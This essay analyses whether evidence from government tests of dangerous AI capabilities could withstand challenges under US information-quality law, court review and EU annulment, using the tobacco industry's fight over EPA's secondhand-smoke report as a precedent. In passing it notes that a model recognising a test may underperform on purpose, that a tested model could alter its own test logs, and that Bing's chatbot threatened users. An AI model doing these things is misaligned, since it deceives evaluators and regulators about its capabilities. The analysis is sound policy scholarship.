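# Can evidence of dangerous AI capabilities survive legal challenges to regulatory science?

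## Dangerous-capability evidence and the legal ways to challenge it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and governments now run their own. In the United States, the government's testing falls mainly to a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. The centre was called CAISI until 2026 and is now called CAISSI. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed the centre's work as automated tests of general ability, national security tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, quick evaluations of new Chinese models, and tests of how well AI agents resist attack.

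Suppose the centre gives a new model 50 exercises in breaking into computer networks and reports that the model completed 20. Another department reads the report and restricts the model's sale. The developer objects that some of the exercises had circulated online, so the solutions were probably in the model's training data; that the testers gave the model tools that no customer gets; and that the scoring program counted half-finished intrusions as successes. An official inside the agency, a judge or conceivably a jury then has to decide who is right. How good the evidence has to be depends partly on what the agency claimed and partly on the legal form of the government's response.

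### What each kind of test can show

The easiest evidence to produce is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a program scores. Anyone who has the questions and the model can run it again. In its draft guidance (AI 800-2), NIST recommends these benchmarks for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but warns that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". For example, a high score on virology questions shows that a model knows a lot of virology, but not that it could guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. Scores also carry sampling error, which press coverage tends to omit. If a model succeeds on 20 of 50 exercises drawn at random from a wider class of similar ones, its score is 40%, but its true success rate on that class could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. In its *New Report*, NIST announced a further publication, AI 800-3, on statistical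 models for this problem.

An agent task comes closer to testing the dangerous act itself. The model gets a goal, a set of tools and a computer environment, and works through many steps without help. Success is often easy to establish, for example by checking whether the agent retrieved a protected file. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI testing institutes, treats agent evaluations separately from benchmarks because they raise extra questions about the agent's reliability, the design of the scaffolding (the software through which a model uses tools) and the configuration of the sandbox (the sealed environment where the test runs). The tester's choices about scaffolding and sandbox affect the result, so a developer who dislikes the result will challenge those choices first. An agent with a good average score can also still fail on its next run, and researchers at Princeton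 University told NIST in a comment on its draft that accuracy alone is not a sufficient objective.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question and provoke the model by hand. People use the term for both adversarial probing, which looks for vulnerabilities, and expert assessment of what the model can do in a field such as microbiology. NAAIMES treats these as separate activities. Either can reveal things that no question-writer thought of. A single conversation in which a model finds and fixes the flaw in a dangerous procedure is strong evidence that it can do so. But a second expert may judge the same conversation differently, and the transcript needed to resolve the disagreement may be too dangerous to publish.

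Unlike these methods, a human uplift trial measures what the model adds to what people could already do. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with an AI model or with other resources such as web search. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups. Such trials are slow and expensive, the groups are usually small, and the volunteers have to work on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. A newer model may come out before the results do.

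Incident reports are the remaining kind of evidence, and the only kind that comes from outside the laboratory. If a criminal used a model to break into a hospital's network, then such an attack is possible. But incident reports can't be used to calculate how often attempts succeed, because failed attempts mostly go unrecorded. The developer also often decides what to publish, and it is hard to know what the criminal would have managed without the model.

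### Capability, the lack of it, and risk

One genuine success is enough to show that a model has a capability. In the example above, the developer might discredit 15 of the 20 completed exercises, but the remaining five would still show that the model can break into some networks of this kind. The 40% figure would no longer hold, so the agency would have to correct its finding if it had headlined that figure instead of publishing only the more modest claim.

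Claims that a model lacks a capability, or has it only below a stated rate, are much harder to support. If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate *p* compatible with that record at the 95% confidence level solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large *n* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Sixty straight failures therefore support no claim stronger than "below 5% per attempt". That may not be reassuring, because an attacker who can try 50 times at a 5% success rate has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once.

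The arithmetic also makes the claim look stronger than it is, because it covers only the conditions of the test. Testers use prompts, tools, extra training and a computing budget to draw out a model's best performance, a process they call elicitation. Someone who puts more effort into elicitation may succeed where they failed, and a model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose. Both sides in a dispute can end up defending a negative claim, which a single counterexample can refute. A developer makes such a claim when it says that its model falls short of a danger threshold, and an agency makes one when it says that a foreign model cannot do what an American one can.

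Showing risk requires more than proving either claim. The yearly harm that a model adds is roughly *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*, where *N* is the number of serious attempts a year, *p*₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model, *p*₀ is the chance without it, and *H* is the harm from a successful attempt. Benchmarks and agent tasks provide evidence about *p*₁. An uplift trial estimates something like *p*₁ − *p*₀ on a stand-in task. No test of a model measures *N*, which depends on how many people want to do harm and who can get access. *N* may also grow if the model leads people to try who otherwise never would have. Safeguards complicate the estimate further, since testers sometimes remove them to see what the underlying model can do. A developer can therefore accept every number in an agency's report and still dispute its use of the word "risk", sometimes correctly.

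### The Information Quality Act

The Information Quality Act (IQA) is the American law most directly concerned with the quality of government information. Congress passed it in December 2000 as a very short section, 515, of an appropriations bill of more than 700 pages, without hearings, debate or a committee report (Copeland and Simpson 2004, *The Information Quality Act*). The act told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to write guidelines for "ensuring and maximizing the quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity of information" that agencies disseminate. Each agency then had to write its own guidelines, report complaints to OMB, and set up a procedure "allowing affected persons to seek and obtain correction". The US Chamber of Commerce expected the act to revolutionize rulemaking, while environmental and consumer groups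 expected regulated companies to use it to stall health and safety standards.

Congress left the key terms undefined, so most of the law's content comes from OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002). It defines "quality" as "an encompassing term comprising utility, objectivity, and integrity". Utility means usefulness to the intended users, including the public. Integrity here means security rather than honesty. Information must be protected from "unauthorized access or revision", so a test log altered by an intruder or by the tested model would fail the integrity standard.

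Objectivity matters most in a scientific dispute, and OMB divided it into presentation and substance. An agency must present information in "an accurate, clear, complete, and unbiased manner" and produce its data and results by "sound statistical and research methods". In the hypothetical case, the leaked exercises and generous scoring concern substance, while a headline that omitted the special tools would concern presentation. If independent outside experts have formally reviewed the work, the agency may generally presume that the work is objective, but a petitioner can overturn that presumption with "a persuasive showing".

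All of this applies only to information that an agency disseminates. OMB defined dissemination as "agency initiated or sponsored distribution of information to the public", and excluded sharing within the government, correspondence with individuals, press releases and material confined to adjudicative processes. These exclusions matter for AI because they tend to put secret evidence outside the act. The testing centre does not disseminate a classified result when it passes it to another department, or its findings when it sends them to a developer in a private letter.

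Stricter rules apply to influential information, which an agency can reasonably expect to have "a clear and substantial impact" on major public policies or on major decisions by private companies and people. *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (Vought, 2019), a memorandum from OMB's acting director, gave agencies a more usable test: information is influential if it serves as "a principal basis for a decision", so that a federal official would find the decision hard to reach without it. If a department restricted a model's sale mainly because of the results of 50 hacking exercises, those results would seem to meet that test. NIST, however, states in its guidelines that it does not expect to disseminate any influential scientific information, because it is not a regulator. That reasoning looks weak, because Vought's test depends on how a federal decision-maker uses the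 information, and the decision-maker can be in another department.

OMB requires influential information to be transparent enough for others to reproduce the results, but it defines reproducibility more leniently than a scientist might expect. Information must be "capable of being substantially reproduced, subject to an acceptable degree of imprecision", with less imprecision allowed as the stakes rise. Analytic results meet this standard if someone else would get similar results by analysing the original data with identical methods. For an AI evaluation, an outsider would score the stored transcripts by the same rules and get about 20 out of 50. Running the model through the exercises again would mean reproducing the original data, and OMB let agencies decide, in consultation with scientists, which kinds of original data could practicably meet a reproducibility requirement. It observed that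 nobody can repeat the radiation exposures that followed the Chernobyl accident. OMB also did not require that other studies had already confirmed a result. An evaluation could therefore satisfy the rule even after the developer had withdrawn the model.

An agency may be unable to publish the transcripts because they contain working attack code or a company's secrets. OMB allowed for "other compelling interests", including privacy, trade secrets and intellectual property, and said the objectivity requirement does not override them. An agency that withholds data or methods for such reasons must instead apply "especially rigorous robustness checks" to its results and document them. In the hacking case, the testers might drop every exercise that could have leaked, score the rest with a second program, and report whether the finding held. The agency must still disclose the data sources, quantitative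 methods and assumptions it used. As a middle course, OMB suggested that a qualified outsider could work under the same confidentiality rules as the original analysts, and cited the Health Effects Institute's reanalysis, published in 2000, of two large studies of air pollution and mortality. Nothing obvious prevents a government laboratory from doing this with a set of dangerous biology questions.

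Agencies that go beyond capability and publish an analysis of risks to health, safety or the environment must meet a separate standard. They must adopt or adapt the principles of the Safe Drinking Water Act, under which an agency specifies, as far as practicable, the population at risk, the expected risk and its upper and lower bounds, the significant uncertainties, and the peer-reviewed studies on both sides. For most AI dangers, nobody could specify all of this with much confidence today. In an urgent situation, such as an imminent threat to homeland security, an agency may temporarily waive the quality standards if its own guidelines allow it.

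OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) adds to these duties by requiring agencies to have qualified specialists review influential scientific information before releasing it. Stricter rules apply to assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that are "novel, controversial, or precedent-setting", a description that fits most government findings about frontier AI. For these assessments, the agency generally may not use its own scientists as reviewers. It must publish the reviewers' instructions and report, and respond to the report in writing. The reviewers judge the science and leave policy to the agency, including how much uncertainty is acceptable. OMB also noted that how the government describes a technology can affect whether it is economically viable. The exemptions are broad, though, and cover certain national security matters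 where review would interfere with "secrecy or promptness", time-sensitive health or safety findings, and many decisions about individual permits and licences. An agency head with a compelling reason may also waive the requirements.

The other document is an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), published in the Federal Register. It tells agencies to publish the data, models and source code behind influential scientific information, to document uncertainties, and to correct violations through IQA procedures. Agency heads have "sole and exclusive discretion" over how far the order applies to national security functions. Congress may go further. In February 2026 the House passed the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (2026), a bill that would require agencies to base their rules and guidance on the best reasonably available evidence.

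### When a company's evidence becomes the government's

Much of the public evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from developers, in the system cards they publish with new models to describe tests and safeguards. System cards, university uplift trials and foreign institutes' evaluations are not agency information, and an agency does not disseminate them merely by linking to them on its website. So a rival or a worried citizen who thinks a system card is wrong cannot use the Information Quality Act (IQA) to have it corrected.

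That changes when an agency adopts the card or relies on it. Vought reminded agencies that the guidelines cover outside information when "agency use of that information provides the appearance of representing agency views", as happens when an agency bases a risk assessment or a policy on it. OMB had worked through a similar case in 2002, in which two agencies sponsor the publication of five peer-reviewed studies that nobody expects to influence policy, and two years later one of the agencies bases a major regulation on them. Before proposing the regulation, that agency must check whether the analytic results meet the reproducibility standard. If they do not, it may use them only with the required transparency and robustness checks. Copeland and Simpson report the counter-argument that citing studies in a proposed rule gives the public access to them but does not disseminate them.

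The executive order requires agencies to release only what is "within the agency's possession", but Vought told them to give the public whatever it needs to reproduce conclusions drawn from non-government sources. If OMB's reading holds, an agency that relies on a system card would have to release the transcripts behind it, which are usually on the developer's servers. In principle, the developer could then object that the government had relied on the developer's own test results without being able to show the data.

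### Four routes of challenge

The IQA provides one way to contest such evidence. Three others come from administrative law, the rules of evidence and the European Union's treaties.

| Route | Who may use it | Against what | Who decides | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for correction under the IQA | An affected person; at NIST, anyone who uses, benefits from or suffers harm from the information | Information that a federal agency has disseminated | The agency; on appeal, officials who took no part in the first decision | Correction, withdrawal or a public notice, in a form the agency chooses |
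| Comments on a proposed rule, then court review | Anyone may comment; those whom the final rule injures may sue | The rule, including the evidence and reasoning behind it | Federal judges, normally on the agency's own record | The court sets the rule aside or sends it back to the agency |
| Exclusion of expert testimony | Any party to a lawsuit | The opinion of the other side's expert | The trial judge | The testimony stays out of the trial, and a claim that depends on it may fail |
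| Annulment in the EU courts | EU institutions and member states; companies and individuals whom the act concerns directly and, in most cases, individually | A binding act of an EU institution or agency | The General Court, with appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice | The court declares the act void, and the institution must comply with the judgment |

A request for correction is the easiest of these to start and probably the weakest. At NIST, the requester writes a letter, explains how the information affects it, and carries the burden of proof. The chief of the division that issued the information makes the first decision. NIST aims to answer within 60 days and may not take more than 120 without the requester's consent. Vought set the 120-day limit for all agencies after finding that they often took a year or more to reply substantively. A requester who loses has 30 days to appeal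 to a more senior official, and neither stage includes a hearing. Chemical companies and farm groups have filed such requests over federal findings on chloroprene and atrazine, with mixed results. In June 2004, a federal district court held that the act does not permit judicial review of an agency's compliance with it, and both the peer review bulletin and the executive order disclaim any right that a private party could enforce.

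Court review has more force, but courts will rarely review a published evaluation that restricts nobody's conduct. They will review a rule that relies on one. Judges then ask whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence (arbitrary-and-capricious review) or, under some statutes, whether the record holds enough evidence for a reasonable mind to accept the finding (substantial evidence). How much proof they demand has varied with the statute. The developer in the hacking example has good reason to raise its complaints about leaked exercises and scoring in its comments on the proposed rule, since courts often refuse to hear objections that nobody raised with the agency.

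Exclusion of expert testimony matters in liability cases, where a state or an injured customer sues a developer and each side's experts explain what the model could do. The judge examines the expert's method under rules that differ between federal and state courts. Developers' experts can be challenged too, and one who testifies that a model lacks a capability has to defend the elicitation behind that claim.

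The American routes also overlap. If someone files a request for correction about information in a proposed rule during the comment period, NIST treats the request as a comment and answers it when it issues the final rule. Under OMB's bulletin, an agency that supports a regulatory action with influential scientific information must put a certificate in the record explaining how it complied with the information-quality guidelines. A company cannot sue to enforce those guidelines, but if it challenges the rule itself, the judge will have the certificate.

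## Secondhand smoke: how the tobacco industry contested a risk assessment

In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. EPA could not ban smoking indoors because Congress had allowed it only to research indoor air. But cities, employers and other agencies could act on the finding. *Health Effects of Passive Smoking*, by the campaign group Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, credits the finding with setting off a wave of state and local smoking laws. Tobacco companies sued within six months. Their lawsuit is a close precedent for a developer that wants a court to strike down a published AI evaluation, and the experience also led one of their consultants to promote what became the IQA.

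### How EPA reached its finding

EPA published two drafts of *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (1992) for comment, and its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, reviewed both. EPA used biological evidence as well as statistics to argue that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. Smoking causes lung cancer, and EPA knew of no dose of smoke too small to cause it. Secondhand smoke contains many of the same carcinogens, non-smokers absorb it, and in laboratory studies it causes cancer in animals and damages DNA.

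The human evidence came from studies of women who had never smoked, comparing those whose husbands smoked with those whose husbands did not. EPA's *Setting the Record Straight* (1994), the agency's reply to an industry advertising campaign, counted 30 such studies from eight countries. In 24 of them the smokers' wives had more lung cancer, and in nine the increase was statistically significant. The dose evidence was stronger, because all 14 studies that looked for a trend found that risk rose with exposure. The trend was statistically significant in ten of them, and EPA put the odds of getting such results by chance at less than one in a billion.

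Those odds rule out luck but not a bias that the studies share. For example, smokers' wives might eat worse than other women, or some women who said they had never smoked might have smoked in the past. EPA replied that the trend also appeared in Japan, where people ate little fat, and that none of the six alternative explanations it had examined was likely to account for the results.

EPA estimated the size of the effect by combining the results of the 11 American studies in a meta-analysis. The relative risk was 1.19, meaning that smokers' wives got lung cancer 19% more often than the comparison women. For smokers themselves, the relative risk is at least ten.

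To get from 1.19 to its estimate of 3,000 deaths a year, EPA had to account for the smoke that the comparison women breathed at work and in restaurants. EPA estimated from measurements of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, that smokers' wives took in about 1.75 times as much smoke as other women. If *b* is the extra risk from background exposure, and extra risk is proportional to exposure, then (1 + 1.75*b*)/(1 + *b*) = 1.19, which gives *b* ≈ 0.34. A smoker's wife would therefore have 1.59 times the risk of a woman who breathed no smoke, and other women would have 1.34 times that risk. Because nearly everyone had some background exposure, it accounted for most of the estimated deaths. EPA attributed 2,200 deaths to smoke at work and in social settings and 800 to smoke at home.

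The estimated death toll was therefore much less certain than the finding that secondhand smoke causes cancer. If the exposure ratio had been 2.5 instead of 1.75, *b* would have been about 0.15, less than half as large. The estimate of deaths from background smoke would have shrunk, but the causal finding would have stood. An AI agency's estimate of yearly harm would likewise be much less certain than its finding that a model has a dangerous capability.

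### The 90% confidence interval

EPA reported a 90% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.35 around its estimate of 1.19. A confidence interval is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. A 90% interval is narrower than a 95% interval because it leaves 5% of the probability beyond each end instead of 2.5%. Researchers usually call an association statistically significant if the interval excludes 1, the value for no effect, so a narrower interval makes significance easier to reach.

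EPA switched from 95% to 90% confidence intervals after its 1990 draft, according to Schachtman Law's *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests* (2012), a critical account by a lawyer. Geoffrey Kabat, an epidemiologist who advised the review panel, objected at the time that a change made after the fact looked like an attempt to influence the result. EPA answered that it had used one-tailed tests in both drafts. Such a test checks only whether exposure raises risk, not whether it lowers it. At the usual 5% level, it has the same lower cut-off as a 90% interval. EPA thought the test appropriate because there was no reason to expect smoke to prevent lung cancer, and said it had also used 90% intervals for radon, nickel and dioxin.

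The published figures are enough to calculate a 95% interval. Confidence intervals for relative risks are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate and a 95% interval extends 1.96. So the standard error is (ln 1.35 − ln 1.04)/(2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.079, and the 95% limits are exp(ln 1.19 ± 1.96 × 0.079), or about 1.02 to 1.39. The lower limit drops from 1.04 to 1.02, so the interval still excludes 1. Rounding in the published figures could bring the lower limit down to about 1.007, but no further. The two-tailed p-value is about 0.03.

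EPA appears not to have needed to loosen its statistical standard to find an effect in the pooled American result, contrary to the most famous charge against the report. Loosening it gained EPA very little and made the agency look as though it had something to hide.

The choice of studies mattered more. The interval's lower limit was 1.02, so adding one large study that found no increase in risk could have pushed it below 1. Critics cited a 1992 study of Missouri women by Brownson and colleagues, which found no overall increase and appeared after EPA's cut-off date. EPA pointed out that the same study found a significant increase among the most heavily exposed women, and that a Florida study published that year had found a 60% increase overall. EPA also said that it had used the meta-analysis mainly to estimate deaths, and that its finding "would be precisely the same" without the meta-analysis.

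### The 1998 ruling

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and others, including a growers' cooperative, sued EPA in a federal court in North Carolina in June 1993. A lawyer for Reynolds told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that EPA had "cherry-picked data from various sources". Judge William Osteen decided the case in July 1998, and Environmental Law Reporter's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Coop. Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (1998) summarises his holdings.

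Osteen first ruled for EPA on its authority. He held that the Radon Gas and Indoor Air Quality Research Act of 1986 allowed the agency to assess and classify secondhand smoke, and that the assessment was not a forbidden regulatory programme because EPA had issued no regulations. He also held that Congress's exclusion of tobacco from the Toxic Substances Control Act did not bar EPA from addressing tobacco under other laws.

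EPA then lost on procedure. The 1986 act required it to set up an advisory group that included industry, but it had consulted only its Science Advisory Board, which Osteen did not accept as a substitute. He also connected this breach to EPA's scientific findings, reasoning that an industry representative would have made EPA answer objections on the record and that the report might then have reached different conclusions.

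His first scientific objection concerned biological plausibility, the argument that secondhand smoke is likely to cause cancer because it resembles the smoke that smokers inhale. He thought there were legitimate questions about this argument. In its own defence, EPA calls the two kinds of smoke chemically similar but rejects the industry's conversion of exposure into "cigarette equivalents" because the proportions of individual compounds differ by factors in the thousands. These claims are in tension, and EPA needed to explain that both can be true because a shared list of carcinogens can show a hazard without establishing the dose.

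The judge's criticism of how EPA selected studies was stronger. Schachtman Law's *EPA Cherry Picking (WOE)* (2012) reports the numbers from his opinion: 33 studies of women married to smokers, 12 of women exposed at work and 13 of women exposed as children. EPA used 31 of the first group and none of the others. Limiting a meta-analysis to one kind of exposure is defensible because it makes the studies comparable. But reviewers from the Science Advisory Board had told EPA in 1991 that it lacked precise criteria for including studies, and the final report still didn't supply them. Osteen wrote that without criteria he could not tell whether the exclusion of unfavourable studies was "coincidence or intentional".

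He also held that EPA would have found no statistically significant association if it had applied its normal methods to the studies it chose. The recalculated interval contradicts this, at least for the pooled estimate. He rejected the defence of the one-tailed test, saying that EPA had assumed what it set out to show. That criticism seems too strong, because the expectation that smoke would do harm came largely from research on smokers, which is separate from the studies of their wives. His complaint about timing was better, because an agency that settles its statistical test before seeing the data never has to defend changing it.

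Osteen concluded that EPA had "publicly committed to a conclusion before research had begun", and he vacated the first six chapters, which covered lung cancer. He left the chapters on children's respiratory illness in place. In *PR Statement by Admin. Browner on Second Hand Tobacco Smoke* (1998), EPA administrator Carol Browner described the ruling as "based on procedural concerns regarding technical aspects" of the study. Her description understates the importance of the missing criteria for selecting studies. A petitioner could raise a similar objection today against any government evaluation that leaves out some of its test tasks without saying why.

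### The appeal, and what later studies found

Four years later a federal appeals court threw out the ruling without considering the science. American courts can generally review an agency's decision only if it is a "final agency action". Judge Widener (2002) explained in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* that such an action must complete the agency's decision-making, and must also determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. Everyone agreed that the report completed EPA's decision-making, but it did not require anybody to do anything.

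Osteen had thought the report's practical effects were enough to make it reviewable. The General Services Administration, which manages federal property, had relied partly on the report when it banned smoking in its vehicles. Widener held that pressure on third parties does not make a report reviewable, and cited a 1992 Supreme Court decision that a state could not challenge the Commerce Secretary's census report because the report itself did not reallocate seats in Congress. He also refused to recognise "de facto regulation", since Congress had barred EPA from regulating under the 1986 act. The court vacated the judgment and ordered the case dismissed. Widener ruled against the industry even though, according to Schachtman Law, he smoked all his life and grew tobacco on his farm.

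Washington Legal Foundation's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* makes a serious opposing argument. It argues that a federal statement that a product causes cancer can severely damage a business, so the business should be able to challenge the statement in court. An AI company could argue the same if it lost customers after a government centre reported that its model helps people build weapons. Under Widener's reasoning, the company would probably have no case until an agency used the report to restrict something. But the 1986 act was unusually explicit in forbidding regulation, so a court might see a report issued under another law differently.

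Later research supported EPA's conclusion. In 1994 Fontham and colleagues published what was then the largest study of its kind, covering women in five American cities. They found a significantly higher risk of lung cancer from exposure to smoke from husbands, at work and in social settings, and EPA stressed that the study had controlled for diet and other likely confounders. In 1997 Hackshaw, Law and Wald pooled 37 studies in the *British Medical Journal* and estimated that living with a smoker raised the risk by 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 36%. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified secondhand smoke as a human carcinogen in 2004.

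The best-known contrary result came from Enstrom and Kabat in 2003. They followed Californians for almost four decades and found no significant link between a spouse's smoking and lung cancer. For women, the relative risk was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.37, so the study was too imprecise to refute the relative risk of 1.24 that Hackshaw and colleagues had found.

EPA was right about secondhand smoke, although parts of its report were poorly documented. A court reviewing the record could have faulted the documentation without finding that EPA's conclusion was wrong. Courts review whether an agency justified its conclusion with the evidence it had, so correct conclusions sometimes fail legal review.

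### How the industry produced doubt

Much of what historians know about the industry's side comes from internal documents that companies were forced to release in lawsuits. The most quoted is a 1969 memorandum from Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker that later joined the suit against EPA. "Doubt is our product," it reads, because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. The memorandum was about smoking itself and predates secondhand smoke becoming a major issue, but the industry later used the same approach on secondhand smoke.

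*Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001), published in the *American Journal of Public Health*, draws on such documents. In February 1993, weeks after EPA's announcement, a Philip Morris vice president wrote to the chief executive that the overriding objective was to discredit the report. The company's public relations firm then set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which presented itself as an independent group worried about bad science in public policy. The coalition took up many subjects besides tobacco, so that secondhand smoke looked like one example of a general problem.

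Philip Morris also promoted rules for "good epidemiology". One proposal would have discounted relative risks of 2 or less as too weak to act on. Epidemiologists do worry about small relative risks, because modest biases can produce them. But under a fixed cutoff, better evidence could not have made the case for acting on secondhand smoke. If the true relative risk is 1.24, a larger study will estimate it more precisely, but the result will still be discounted.

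In 2005 Schick and Glantz reported in *Tobacco Control* on unpublished experiments from the 1980s at a laboratory that Philip Morris owned in Cologne. When animals inhaled fresh smoke from the burning end of a cigarette, the main ingredient of secondhand smoke, it was about four times as toxic per gram of particles as the smoke that smokers draw in. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major cigarette companies had committed fraud, partly by publicly denying dangers of secondhand smoke that they recognised internally. Kessler also accepted an expert's defence of EPA's one-tailed test. Schachtman Law correctly objects that the confidence interval's lower limit is the same whatever the interval is called.

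### Two accounts of where the Information Quality Act came from

The loss over secondhand smoke led Jim Tozzi, a former senior OMB official turned industry consultant, to think the law had a gap. *Truth and Science Betrayed* (McGarity, Shapiro and colleagues, 2005) traces his role using Philip Morris's files. Before EPA had finished its report, the company gave Tozzi the first of many $300,000 grants to bring together other industries threatened by EPA's risk assessments. A February 1992 memorandum links Tozzi's institute to a plan to have utility, paper and diesel companies press for a new government policy on risk assessment. The policy would have stopped agencies from disseminating claims about health risks that "objective science" did not support.

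In November 1997 Tozzi's Center for Regulatory Effectiveness circulated an outline for a law on the quality of federal information. The Center observed that information can have large effects even without a regulation that could go through administrative or congressional review. The secondhand smoke report had had such effects. Tozzi got similar language into a House committee report in 1998. A Philip Morris contract request for 1999 set out payments to Tozzi's firm of $65,000 a month, up to $780,000, to encourage agencies to carry out the provisions. In 1999 Tozzi proposed that once a correction procedure existed, someone could petition the National Toxicology Program, a federal research programme, over its information on secondhand smoke and sue over a refusal. In 2000 Tozzi persuaded Representative Jo Ann Emerson to put nearly the same language into the appropriations bill that became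 law.

McGarity and colleagues wrote for an advocacy group and wanted Congress to repeal the act. But they quote company documents and give their dates. Baba, Cook, McGarity and Bero also gave a similar account the same year in a peer-reviewed article, *Legislating "Sound Science"*.

Supporters of the law describe its origins differently. In *A Closer and More Current Look at the "Information Quality Act"*, Kelly (2018) argues that it carried out duties Congress had already put in the Paperwork Reduction Act. The 1995 version of that 1980 statute told OMB to develop standards for the information that agencies disseminate, and the text of the IQA cites two of the statute's sections. Kelly says critics who call the IQA a rider without a legislative history have ignored years of committee reports on the earlier statute. He was general counsel of Tozzi's centre and worked on the IQA with congressional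 staff, so he is also an interested witness, but his point about the text is easy to check.

Mark Greenwood, a lawyer for a coalition of companies, defended the Act more modestly in *The Information Quality Act: How a Sunshine Statute Brought a Perfect Storm* (2005), calling it a small step towards open government. He counted 58 requests for correction at three agencies that dealt with health and the environment: 34 from industry, 11 from private citizens, eight from public interest groups and five from government bodies or members of Congress. None of the 58 had succeeded in full.

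The two accounts mostly explain different things. The company documents show why somebody pushed for the act in the late 1990s and who paid, while the earlier statute shows why Congress could regard the language as routine. Neither settles whether the rules are good. If EPA had followed a rule in 1992 to publish its methods in full, it would have had to state how it chose its studies, as its own reviewers had asked. But the same procedure can keep an agency busy for months over a finding that nobody seriously doubts, and that danger became clearer once chemical makers began to file petitions.

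### Telling manufactured doubt from honest criticism

Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort by an interested party to make evidence of harm look weaker than that party knows or has reason to think it is. The quality of an objection therefore can't show whether the doubt is manufactured. Kabat and Philip Morris made the same complaint about the confidence interval, and it was as valid or invalid from one as from the other. The tobacco record suggests four better tests.

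The most decisive test is whether the party's public claims contradict what it privately knows, as Philip Morris's claims contradicted its Cologne experiments. A company that publishes results that hurt it has at least partly passed this test. Another test is whether the party hides its funding. Industry funds plenty of honest research, and readers can allow for that when they know about it. The sound science coalition would have been much less persuasive if it had carried its sponsor's name.

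A third test is whether any study could satisfy the critics' demand if the harm were real. A demand to control for diet passes, because Fontham and colleagues did so, but a demand for a relative risk above 2 fails if the true figure is 1.24. The last test is whether critics will name in advance the evidence that would change their minds, and then stick to it. S.J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped to run the company's campaign and later turned against it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him calling the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

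Outsiders can rarely apply the first two tests in time. The Cologne results took some twenty years to reach the public, and the payments to Tozzi came out long after they had served their purpose. The other two tests require only the public argument, so an agency can apply them during a dispute. In the hypothetical case of the 50 hacking exercises, if a developer objects that some had leaked, the agency can answer the criticism by rescoring without them. If the developer then rejects the new result on the grounds that no laboratory exercise resembles a real attack, the agency should ask what kind of test would resemble one.

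These tests can help an official decide whether to grant another delay or whom to appoint to a review panel, but the agency must still answer the criticism. Schachtman Law complains that EPA's defenders often attacked the industry's motives and rarely engaged with the details of its criticism, and that complaint has some force on the selection of studies. A judge who finds that the agency excluded a study without explanation will not excuse the omission because a cigarette company pointed it out.

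### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

AI researchers have had a version of this argument since 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the most expensive models. Members of Congress who opposed it wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". That autumn, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address.

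The case for this is stronger than the comparison with tobacco suggests. Researchers disagree about which AI risks are serious, and a strict rule aimed at the wrong one does harm and is hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues also asked for research on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Without it, a government may restrict a model for giving information available in any library. They also proposed that stronger policy commitments should require stronger evidence, which leaves room for lighter measures when the evidence is weaker.

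Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. And an unprecedented harm leaves no record until it happens, just as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights did not reveal that the tenth would fail. Governments that wait for better evidence may wait indefinitely, because developers control most of it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited the same situation. Casper and colleagues compare the letter on SB 1047 with a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action to show how alike they sound.

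Similar wording proves little, since "we need more evidence" is sometimes true. Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a model, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to adopt reporting duties sooner, because those duties produce evidence. They listed 15 process measures and found only one fully in place in the United States in February 2025, a government AI institute. California has since required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that reporting may lead to stricter rules later, but answer that policymakers would then be acting on what they had learned.

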